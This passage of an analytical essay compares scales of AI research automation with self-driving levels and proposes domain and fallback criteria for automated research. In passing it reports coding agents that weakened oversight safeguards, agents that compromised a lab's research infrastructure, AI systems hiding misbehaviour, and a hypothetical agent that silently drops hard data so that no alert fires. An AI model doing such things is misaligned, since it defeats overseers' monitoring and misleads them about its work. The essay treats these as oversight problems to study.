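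Takahashi gives no dates for the higher levels. His milestones are conditions that have to hold before a level becomes practical:

- Level 0 needed only digital computers, which arrived in the 1940s.
- Level 1 needs a problem with sharp boundaries and a search space that someone can formalise completely. Route planning on a phone already meets this condition.
- Level 2 needs laboratory robots that produce a lot of good data. The mathematics of choosing experiments is mature, and in the mid-2020s laboratories were adopting such systems quickly.
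- Level 3 needs existing knowledge in machine-readable form, such as databases of proteins and metabolic reactions, plus a model that the system can update and use for simulation.
- Level 4 needs a way to connect raw measurements to concepts, including concepts that nobody has named yet.
- Level 5 needs an understanding of the stated purpose that is good enough to remove its ambiguities.
- Level 6 needs spontaneity, meaning the ability to generate new goals, and most work on this is still theoretical.

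The discovery of Neptune illustrates what Level 4 adds. Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers explained the deviation by proposing a planet that no existing model included. A Level 3 system restricted to adjusting the orbits of known planets could not have proposed it.

The steps are uneven, as they are in J3016. Takahashi considers Level 3 fairly close to Level 2, because a laboratory that already has robots running experiments in a loop needs to add only the model. He also admits that the number and order of the middle levels are partly arbitrary. Language models give a reason to doubt the order, because a chatbot can propose a purpose for a research project, which is part of Level 6, even if it can't carry out the Level 2 experiments the project requires.

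The AI Scientist uses language models in a set workflow to propose ideas, edit code, run experiments, write a paper and review it. Takahashi places it at Level 4 only within a narrow area, where a hypothesis usually takes the form "this change will raise that score" and a computer can test it. He deliberately left problem difficulty out of his levels, and notes that SAE's levels, by contrast, combine the range of conditions with the machine's share of the driving. He expects that a scientific AI could reach Level 4 on trivial problems but remain at Level 2 on complex ones.

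Leaving out difficulty keeps the scale simple, but "Level 4" then means little until someone specifies the field and the kind of problem. The same applies to Level 6, the top level, which would include a system that chose and completed its own tiny projects in one narrow area of chemistry. Takahashi accepts this consequence because he treats autonomy and performance as independent. He even allows that an artificial cell could qualify in a broad sense if it developed its own internal symbols by trial and error to survive.

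The scale has no criterion for fallback, meaning how a failure is handled. A laboratory could give its system a purpose, have a technician clear jammed pipettes every night, and still rate the system at Level 5. Under J3016, the level would depend on whether the robot stops safely when a pipette jams or keeps spoiling samples until the technician arrives.

Takahashi does discuss one problem for anyone trying to step in. He suggests that in experimental science, a machine at Level 4 or above might form concepts tied to its own robots and sensors, and that people might be unable to follow its explanations. If he is right, people would find the research hardest to check at the levels where they contribute least to it. He notes that forcing the machine to link each new concept to human ones might slow its move away from human concepts, but it is unknown how much this would reduce its performance.

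### Epoch AI's rubric and task list

Forecasters predict when there will be an automated AI researcher by extending trends in computing power or in the length of task that AI systems can complete. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, objects that these trends are easy to measure but don't show which parts of the work AI can do. Economists study automation in other jobs with O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher begins with analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

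Epoch therefore compiled its own list of over sixty tasks at frontier AI companies from existing literature and brainstorming. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the project, lists the six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, covers watching training runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping a deployed model reliable for its users. Epoch split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It also made finer distinctions for tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

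Epoch then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. The last column of the table is an invented example that applies the rubric to watching a training run.

| Rating | Division of work | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the graphs |
| 1: Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but changes neither how the work happens nor who does it | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
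| 2: Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that alerts her when the error rate jumps |
| 3: Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI traces the jump to a bad batch of data and prepares two fixes, and she picks one |
| 4: Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output | AI watches all night, removes the bad batch and restarts the run, and she checks its work |
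| 5: Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | Nobody checks |

J3016 leaves strategic decisions out of the driving task. Epoch's task list handles them well by making deciding a separate category and rating it like the others. A company can then report that AI leads its experiment coding but only assists in choosing experiments, without first settling whether choosing experiments is part of research. A reader who thinks choosing the question is most of the skill can look only at the rows for deciding.

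Epoch presents the list as a first attempt and calls the ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that a list based on how people work could miss progress by other routes. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems may share theirs in other ways. If nobody writes memos any more, a rule that every task must reach 5 would still require a 5 on a task that no longer exists.

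Epoch records only one condition, the type of task. A single rating for watching training runs covers both a two-hour run on one chip and a three-month run on an entire cluster, although a mistake in the second could waste millions of dollars. The rubric also leaves out what happens when AI gets stuck. At a rating of 4, the supervisor presumably deals with it, but at 5, "little or no" involvement could mean that nobody ever helps or that an engineer helps once a month.

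### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has applied Epoch's rubric to its own research. It published the results as the Anthropic R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (September 2026). The index labels the ratings AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for "automation level".

The Chinese technology site IT之家 described Anthropic's method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organised them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

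Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) as of August, up from below 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Subtracting the AL4 share leaves more than 64% at AL3, where Claude collaborated.

The meaning of "26% of the work" depends on how one weights the tasks. Suppose AI leads 26 of a laboratory's 100 tasks. If those 26 would take a person one hour each and the other 74 would take ten hours each, AI leads only about 3% of the work measured in human hours. If the 26 would take ten hours each and the other 74 one hour each, AI leads 78%. An overall share can also hide a line of research that AI runs almost alone.

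In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to have AI evaluate work produced by AI. Using a separate model as grader helps only partly, since two versions of Claude may share blind spots. The records may also favour AI, because Claude's work leaves a full transcript, while a researcher who rejects a bad idea in conversation may leave no record. Still, the same method with the same grader could detect a rise from under 1% to 26%, even if both figures were somewhat too high. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* fairly calls the index a prototype.

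Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the figure is only indirect evidence of speed, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while slow training runs delayed the project as much as before.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined speed more directly, using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That fits the absence of any work at AL5, but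 it doesn't confirm the 26%. McCandlish also said that Anthropic had redacted much of the report, which makes it harder for others to check.

### Why AL4 may be closer to SAE Level 2

IT之家 likened Anthropic's scale to the levels for self-driving cars, a natural comparison because both scales run from 0 to 5. Under J3016's definitions, AL4 appears to correspond to Level 2, although the shared numbering could easily lead a reader to match it with Level 4. This correspondence is inferred from the definitions and is not Epoch's claim.

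A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed while the driver watches for events the feature may miss. At AL4, AI completes most of the task while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. In both cases, the person still does part of the work of noticing and fixing errors. Under J3016, the driver keeps this role even if the feature runs for a long time without mistakes.

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to find out whether training a small model on short documents first improves its mathematics, then goes home for the night. The system works unaided for 14 hours, writes the code, restarts two crashed runs, and reports a clear improvement. The next morning she discovers that some of the test questions had slipped into the training data, so the result is worthless. The system led the task and worked alone for an impressively long time, but it missed the most important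 event, the data leak, and she had to respond to it.

The most obvious reason to resist the comparison with Level 2 is timing. A Level 2 driver can't look away for long, but the researcher slept while the system detected and handled two crashes. On this view, the system resembles a Level 4 car whose operator reviews a recording of each trip afterwards.

The difference in timing, however, comes partly from how quickly errors do harm. A missed pedestrian is an emergency within a second or two. A false result usually does harm only when somebody relies on it, for instance by using the new recipe in an expensive training run, so a check the next morning may come early enough. The researcher's review then serves the same purpose as the driver's watching. But errors that do harm immediately, such as deleting a dataset or breaking into another organisation's computers, have to be caught before the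 action goes through. At Anthropic, according to Raj, an automated monitor checks every action that its research and engineering agents take. If the monitor counts as part of the system, the system is continuously watching itself, which would put it above Level 2 for that kind of error.

Another problem is that an SAE level describes an intended role, whereas Anthropic's index describes what people and AI did in July. The rating could be AL4 whether a researcher supervised Claude because it needed supervision or because her manager required it.

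One could tell these cases apart by looking at the corrections. If the researcher reads the report and decides she would rather know about coding than mathematics, she has changed the destination, as a passenger may in any car, but if she finds the leaked test questions, she has corrected an error. A laboratory where nearly all corrections were changes of mind would have a case for placing its system near Level 4. J3016's strict rule about rare cases would still count against Level 4 if a few reports contained serious errors that only a person could catch.

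Approval also has a different meaning in research. Nobody reviews a licensed driver's trips, but colleagues and referees routinely review the work of excellent scientists without concluding that the scientists did only part of it. A person's approval of an AI system's output therefore doesn't show that the system needs a supervisor. A better test would compare the review with what a competent human colleague would receive for the same work. If the AI system's code gets the same half-hour review as everyone else's, the review is little evidence of the system's level. If somebody has to repeat the system's analysis from scratch, the review is part of doing the task.

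AL4 thus covers some arrangements that belong at Level 2 and others that are closer to Level 4. The 26% figure supports the claim that Claude does most of the labour in a quarter of the measured work, but it doesn't show how much of that work could safely continue without supervisors.

### Where the scales put the choice of objective

The top levels of the scales differ mainly in whether AI must choose its own goals. Takahashi summarizes SAE Level 5 as the person only naming the destination. At the corresponding Level 5 on his own scale, people supply a purpose and the system does the rest. He also adds a Level 6, which has no equivalent in driving.

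In September 2026, a team at the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence in China used a scale whose top level includes this choice. The ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a language model with about 7.4 billion parameters that the team trained from scratch with help from AI agents. The researchers gave the agents a shared store of instructions, tested scripts and debugging experience, so that an agent could run a task, read the feedback and try again.

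Their scale runs from L1 to L5, with level names that resemble SAE's, and at L5 the system forms the research objectives itself. Nine core contributors rated how autonomously the agents had worked at different stages. They rated the agents as more autonomous in running experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the architecture and the learning algorithm, which depended more on human judgement. The exact scores deserve little weight because only nine people gave ratings, and they had built the workflow themselves. But they had watched the work directly, unlike Anthropic's AI grader, and the pattern agrees with McCandlish's summary of METR's findings.

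L5 requires more than SAE Level 5 does because the system must set its own objective, while a person still chooses where a Level 5 car goes. Suppose a person gives a research system a single instruction, to make a small model better at competition mathematics without making it worse at coding. The system chooses the approach, abandons two failed attempts, builds the data, trains the model, handles every breakdown and delivers the result. If it could do the same for any aim that a typically skilled researcher could reasonably pursue, it would satisfy a close research equivalent of SAE Level 5. It would still fall short of L5 because a person supplied the objective.

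In another respect, forming objectives is a weak requirement. A ten-line program that picks research questions at random forms its own objectives, though most of them will be useless. Whether a system may set its own goals depends largely on people's permission, but setting good ones takes skill. A research scale whose top level is the choice of objectives needs to distinguish permission from skill, because otherwise a company could reach that level by removing the person who rejects bad ideas.

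Anthropic's AL5 is harder to place. Epoch's wording applies to one task at a time, so AI could perform every engineering task at AL5 while people chose all the aims. Mint describes AL5 at Anthropic more broadly, as a system that identifies a problem, determines the work required, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement. Identifying a problem could mean ordinary monitoring, such as finding a fault in the data pipeline, or it could mean choosing a question worth a year of research. In the second case, AL5 includes choosing the aims and so resembles Takahashi's Level 6.

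### Scales for users and for software engineering

K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), define five levels by the role of the user:

1. An operator makes the decisions and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. A consultant gives expertise and preferences when the agent, which now takes the lead, seeks them.
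4. An approver responds only when the agent meets an obstacle or needs consent for a risky step.
5. An observer follows the agent's activity and can stop it, but does not take part.

Their approver is the closest match on any of these scales to a fallback-ready user. The agent works alone until it needs a password or is about to make a purchase, then waits for a person to respond. Waiting is usually much safer for software than for a car on a freeway, so the approver may have an hour to respond, while a Level 3 driver has ten seconds. The role still depends on the agent detecting that it needs help, so an agent that misjudges its experiment as going well won't contact anyone.

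Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's ability and the environment where it works. This makes their approach close to J3016, where levels describe intended roles. It also means that their level numbers, like Takahashi's, don't specify the domain.

Ahmed Hassan and colleagues, in *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), propose levels for programming that take the domain into account. Level 0 is manual coding, Level 1 is assistance with the next few words of code, Level 2 is agents that complete a stated task, and Level 3 is agents that pursue a broader goal. Level 4 is autonomy in a specialised domain, and Level 5 is autonomy across domains in general. This distinction between the top two levels is almost the same as SAE's.

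The table matches the upper steps of all these scales with the SAE levels. The matches are inferences, and several depend on facts that the scales don't record.

| Step | Nearest SAE level | What the match depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch and Anthropic, AL3 | 1 or 2 | How much of the work AI does between a person's decisions |
| Epoch and Anthropic, AL4 | 2, in some cases closer to 4 | Whether the supervisor repairs errors or only changes the aims |
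| Epoch and Anthropic, AL5 | 3, 4 or 5 | What "little" human involvement consists of, and how wide the domain is |
| Takahashi, Level 5 | Any from 2 to 5 | Whether anyone supervises the research after supplying the purpose |
| Takahashi, Level 6, and ZGCM-1, L5 | None | SAE leaves the choice of destination to people at every level |
| Feng and colleagues, approver | 3 | Whether the agent can reach a safe state if nobody answers |
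| Hassan and colleagues, Levels 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 | Whether the system also performs the fallback |

The approver role could move up to Level 4 if the agent always saved its work, released its computers and stopped safely when nobody replied. Takahashi's Level 5 has the widest range because knowing who set the purpose doesn't show who watches the experiments.

Hassan and colleagues' scale comes closest to the SAE boundary between limited and unlimited domains, but its term "specialised" is broad. A system that builds ordinary shopping websites and one that writes control software for pacemakers would both be at Level 4. To know what each could do without supervision, a customer would need a written list of languages, project sizes, permissions and available tests.

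## What an operational design domain for AI research would specify

An operational design domain for AI research would specify the conditions under which an AI research system is claimed to work. Weather and road type have no obvious counterparts in research, so it would need its own categories. Seven seem necessary: the type of task, its length, how clearly success can be checked, the computing power available, the system's permissions, whether its actions can be undone, and how close the work is to known methods.

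This list is a proposal by analogy with driving. A condition belongs on the list if changing it alters what the system can do or how much harm the system's mistakes cause.

### Type and length of task

OpenAI's researchers delegate work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often these agents finish without human help and shows that the rate depends heavily on the type of task. The table combines its estimates for August to October as given in three press accounts: EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the Russian technology site ixbt's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026)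 ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own").

| Work | Finished without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, as a whole category | 69% |
| Analysis, as a whole category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure, as a whole category | 43% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
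| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

An agent was about three times as likely to finish a monitoring job alone as to finish a piece of inference code alone. According to TechRadar, agents were also considerably worse at launching training runs than at monitoring them, so even "training runs" would be too broad an entry in an operational design domain.

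The figures don't isolate the effect of task type. Monitoring jobs may have been shorter than the others, and researchers chose what to delegate, so they may have kept the hardest monitoring for themselves. Someone deciding whether to hand over inference code still needs the rate for inference code, not an average. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make a similar case for AI models in general. They call this kind of uneven competence "jagged" and propose measuring a profile of it for each model.

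Task length also matters. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

A limit on task length means little without a success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and faulty tools. The figure for Google's agents is about nine minutes. If users accept a success rate slightly below 50%, the domain for OpenAI's agents extends to tasks of two to four hours.

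### How clearly anyone can check success

At 80% success, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the 16 minutes that Naam finds at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Naam also points to a selection effect, since a benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over the messy ones that researchers meet at work.

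METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup has a similar limit because it rests on clearly defined tasks. METR found that progress had reached 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The newsletter warns that these gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

Errors can go unnoticed even in mathematics, where standards are strict, and most AI experiments have nothing as exact as a proof to check. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others.

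Safety research can be even harder to check. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems may try to hide their misbehaviour, which makes it difficult to tell whether a new method has made them safer or only better at hiding. A domain entry of "checkable" would not distinguish this case from a sorting program, which is easy to test. The entry would be more useful if it named the check, how long it takes and how often it passes bad work.

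### Compute, permissions and reversibility

The available computing power limits which experiments a system can run. A system with one chip can compare training methods on tiny models, but it can't find out which method is best at full scale. Its success rate on the small comparisons doesn't show how well it would use 10,000 chips.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies report how much compute their AI agents may allocate to experiments without human approval. It focuses more on loss of control than on performance. An agent with more compute can run more and larger experiments before anyone checks them. Chan and colleagues likewise propose that companies track how they distribute compute and keep lists of what their AI systems are permitted to do.

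Permissions need a separate entry because a system with little compute can still do damage if it has access to the wrong files. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A domain should state what the system is technically able to access as well as what its instructions allow. Similarly, a self-driving car company can keep its cars off a bridge by programming the software to avoid it or by putting up a barrier.

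Reversibility is how easily an action's effects can be undone. If an agent makes a thousand bad code edits overnight, an engineer can restore the old version. If it deletes the only copy of a dataset, its earlier good work does not make up for the loss. Pistillo and colleagues identify a class of decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong, such as approving a costly training run or weakening the oversight of AI agents. They point out that Epoch AI's task list includes the decision to commit large amounts of compute but omits safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax monitoring. A domain that took its task types from that list would have to add them.

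### Closeness to known methods

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. In an April analysis of the contest's record history, METR (2026) found four records between late 2025 and early 2026 that credited an AI agent alongside a person. Two improved kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. All four were real improvements, but METR rated none of them as deep or as a breakthrough. It also warned against concluding that agents have fewer deep ideas than people, since there were only four records and no team had disclosed how much computing it had used.

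Interviews at OpenAI suggest the same. According to ixbt, researchers in safety and post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training researchers, who work on the initial training, said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. The researchers were speaking from memory and had some pride at stake. The Rundown AI reports that one of them nevertheless expressed "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

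Closeness to known methods is the hardest of the seven conditions to specify because nobody has a way to measure it. A company might require that every step have a published or in-house precedent. It would also have to date this requirement, since a new method may become standard within months.

### Two domains written out

The table specifies all seven conditions for two hypothetical systems, one that speeds up kernels and one that designs a new model architecture (the basic structure of the network).

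| Condition | Faster kernels | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Rewrite an existing kernel for one named chip so that it runs faster and gives the same answers | Find a better design for the company's next large model, from first idea to recommendation |
| Length | Up to 8 hours' work for an experienced kernel engineer | Unknown; months or years |
| Check | Answers match the old kernel's within a set tolerance on 10,000 inputs, some of them hidden from the system; at least 5% faster over 100 timed runs | Lower error in small models with equal compute, then in a full-size model, including on abilities that nobody can list in advance |
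| Compute | 8 chips for 24 hours | Thousands of small runs and several large ones; total unknown |
| Permissions | Edit one copy of the code; no internet, no changes to the tests, no release to users | Change the training code, choose data, start runs on the main cluster, use the evaluation suite |
| Reversibility | Complete, apart from 24 hours of chip time; one command restores the old kernel | Partial; a failed full-size run wastes its whole budget |
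| Closeness to known methods | Documented chip; known techniques such as merging steps or rearranging memory | No limit, since a limit could exclude the designs the system is meant to find |

An engineer can verify almost every entry in the kernel column before the system starts or while it runs. The boundary still has gaps. The system might beat the timing test by reusing answers it has already computed, or produce a kernel that fails on a rare input outside the 10,000. But the goal stays the same, so the company can add a test whenever it finds a gap.

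AI agents may still struggle in a domain that is easy to define. Some kernel work probably falls under inference code, where OpenAI's agents finished only a quarter of their assignments alone. The kernel column shows where the claim applies, but the company would still have to measure the success rate there.

The entries in the architecture column are vague because they depend on what the system discovers. A design that looks best in small models may lose its advantage in large ones, so the number of large runs needed is unknown at the start. A promising design may also run slowly on existing chips. The system then has to write new kernels or abandon the design for a reason unrelated to its merits, and either choice changes the type of task halfway through the project.

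The company could shrink the domain by asking the system to test 50 listed variants of attention (the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another) in models of one size, and to rank them by error after a fixed amount of training. This domain would be nearly as easy to bound as the kernel work, but whoever wrote the list would have done much of the designing.

The automated AI researcher that companies hope to build would have a vaguer domain than an agent that optimises kernels, and its decisions would have larger consequences. In Pistillo and colleagues' comparison of the two, the kernel agent can decide only how efficiently models run, while the automated researcher could shape how the next model is trained and tested.

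### What an overall share can hide

Suppose two laboratories each do research in a month that would take people 1,200 hours. Each laboratory has 20 lines of research, and each line takes 60 hours, with 10 hours in each of Epoch's six categories, from deciding what to study to communicating the results.

In the first laboratory, AI leads 15 of the 60 hours in each of the 20 lines, spread evenly over the categories. That is 300 of the 1,200 hours, or 25%. In the second, AI leads all 60 hours in four lines and another 60 hours scattered across the other 16, which is also 300 hours, or 25%.

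| | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share of work that AI leads | 25% | 25% |
| Share in each of the six categories | 25% | 25% |
| Lines in which AI leads every task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

In the second laboratory, AI leads every step of four projects, from question to result. If one of them selects training data for the next model, AI is already leading a complete loop of AI improvement, but the overall figure doesn't show this. Pistillo and colleagues make this objection to Anthropic's index, which gives automation levels only as shares of all the company's work, such as the 26% at AL4. Like this example, the index weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI.

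Their remedy is for companies to report automation levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag is essential because the two laboratories in the example have identical shares in all six categories, so a report by category alone would look the same for both.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes this yet. OpenAI gives success rates by category but no automation levels, while Anthropic gives levels but no categories. A regulator could use four flagged lines to decide where to look, but the flags would not prove that people were no longer involved, because "leads" still means that a person supervises and approves the output.

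### If research means leaving known conditions

A sceptic could accept all seven headings and still deny that research has a domain. Driving on a freeway doesn't change what kind of road it is, but a successful experiment changes what people know and therefore which methods count as known, so the domain changes each time the system succeeds. The system may also be unable to detect when it has left the domain. A robotaxi can detect fog, but a research system has no comparable signal that an ordinary problem has turned into a new one.

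An agent training a small model may see the error rate suddenly jump. The cause may be a corrupted file, which is routine, or an instability that nobody has described before. The agent can't tell which until it has investigated. If the problem is new, the agent will by then have either done original research outside its domain or settled on a familiar but wrong explanation. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that people must spend considerable effort correcting, which suggests that the second outcome is a real danger.

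Much of the work in a research laboratory is routine. Somebody has to watch training runs, fix broken data pipelines and repeat old tests on new models, and these jobs usually change little from week to week. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when OpenAI sorted its agents' activity by Epoch's categories, it found growing use in implementation and experiments, while high-level planning remained rare.

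For such work, a laboratory can set limits that don't require the system to recognise novelty. It might stop the agent after six hours, $500 of compute or three failed repairs, or whenever two independent attempts disagree. A familiar problem will usually stay within these limits. Stopping too early only wastes some time, so the laboratory can set the limits cautiously, just as a prudent robotaxi company stops its cars before fog gets too thick to drive in.

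This works for problems that cause visible trouble, but it fails when an experiment goes smoothly and gives a wrong answer, for instance because test questions have leaked into the training data. The run is short and cheap, and a second run agrees with the first because it uses the same contaminated data, so none of the limits takes effect. An experienced person may distrust the result because it looks too good, but that judgement depends on knowing what the method ought to achieve, which nobody knows for a new method.

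The reply also doesn't support a claim of full automation. Suppose 80 days of a 100-day project are routine and AI does that work instantly. The project still takes 20 days, so it goes at most five times as fast, and people do all the remaining work. Help Net Security says more generally that tasks that resist automation take up a growing share of researchers' workloads and could slow progress.

AI may be able to do some of that remaining work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Choosing between ideas is well outside routine work. However, the experiment's conditions were unusually well defined, because the systems were given both ideas and the benchmark determined which was better.

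The objection therefore doesn't rule out domains for routine work, provided that somebody can still catch errors that give no obvious sign. It is much stronger against a domain whose task type is "original research", because that entry excludes nothing and gives the system no boundary to detect.

### Work that no longer looks human

A further weakness of a research domain is that AI systems may not divide research into the tasks that people do, as Epoch AI warned about its own list. Driving domains mostly avoid this problem because roads keep their lanes and junctions whoever drives on them.

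Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (word fragments), which one person would need roughly 4,000 years to read. It is hard to measure such a task in human hours, since no person would attempt it that way.

Task type and task length are the least reliable conditions, because both describe work as people organise it, and an AI system may work differently. Limits on compute, permissions and reversibility are more reliable. A limit of eight chips or a ban on internet access means the same thing whether the system reasons like an engineer or tries ten million variations at random. A domain meant to last several years should be defined mainly by these limits and by the check applied to the final result, with human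 hours as a rough guide to task length.

### Who would replace the typically skilled driver?

Even an unlimited domain needs a benchmark, since no system could succeed at every conceivable piece of research. SAE Level 5 uses a "typically skilled human driver" as its benchmark, which works fairly well because most adults learn to drive and learn much the same skills.

Researchers have much less in common than drivers do. Someone excellent at analysing a model's behaviour may be unable to write a fast kernel, and neither skill helps much in keeping a cluster of 10,000 chips running. If the benchmark is one typical researcher, a system could pass while failing at most of what a laboratory does. If it is a typical specialist in each field, the system must match the combined skills of hundreds of people. The second benchmark is closer to what people mean by full automation, and it is far more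 demanding than requiring a car to match one driver.

OpenAI has used a narrower benchmark, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It announced in September that it had reached this goal. The benchmark sets a level of difficulty only for work whose goals someone has already made clear, so it can't define the scope of an unlimited domain.

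Agents can also be compared with human researchers on cost. In a July study of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, so one could test whether an agent can deliver the same improvement for less. Few people would misread a result in dollars, but the comparison requires a contest with a single number to improve. An agent that improves the speedrun cheaply may also be useless at anything else, so cost measures how well a system works at one point in the domain but not how wide the domain is.

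Whoever serves as the human benchmark needs the same resources as the machine. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading researchers who estimate that a company employing all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than today's companies. A system with a large cluster could outperform a typical researcher with one chip even if it were no better at research.

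Tools raise the same problem in a way that has no equivalent in driving. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would rather have lost 40% of the team than the best agents for three months. If a "typically skilled researcher" is a person with such agents, the benchmark rises whenever the systems it is supposed to measure improve.

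The SAE clause avoids this by specifying a driver in a "conventional vehicle". A research version could specify teams of specialists with the tools of a stated year, such as 2022, and as much compute as the system gets. An unlimited domain would then cover every problem on which such teams could reasonably make progress. "Reasonably" is again vague, and the vagueness matters more here than in driving. Most drivers who set out in ordinary weather arrive, but good research teams often fail, and it may take years to learn whether the team or the problem was the cause.

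## Who takes over when automated research fails

An AI agent is training a language model overnight when the error rate jumps, and its two attempted repairs fail. If it pages an engineer, it behaves like a Level 3 car alerting its user to take over. If it saves its work, frees the chips and waits until morning, it behaves like a Level 4 car pulling over. A third response has no counterpart in the driving fallback. The agent might get rid of the problem by dropping the hardest tenth of the training data, and the run would then finish on time without anyone getting an alert.

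The table carries over the rest of the fallback.

| In a car | In a research process |
|---|---|
| Request to intervene | An alert that describes a problem and asks a person to act, such as "two repairs failed: restart or stop?" |
| Evident vehicle failure | A fault that staff notice without an alert, such as a cluster going dark |
| Fallback-ready user | A person on call who can understand the problem and has permission to stop the run |
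| Time to respond | The time before the fault does lasting harm, from seconds for a deleted dataset to weeks for a false result |
| Minimal risk condition | A paused run, a rolled-back change or a withheld release |

The list includes permission because an engineer, unlike a driver who can just press the brake, may need another team's consent before stopping that team's experiment.

### Stopping a laboratory

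To pause a run safely, the agent has to save the model's current state, release the chips and lose its permission to start new jobs. Rolling back a change restores an earlier version of the code or data, but this works only if no other experiments have built on the faulty version. Withholding a release protects customers, but not the company's own staff if they are already using the model.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for deployment. Some other work resumed under stronger controls. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model further because of early evidence that it might have critical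 cyber capabilities. Over the following week, chip use for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Chip use for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that total chip use fell by only about 2%.

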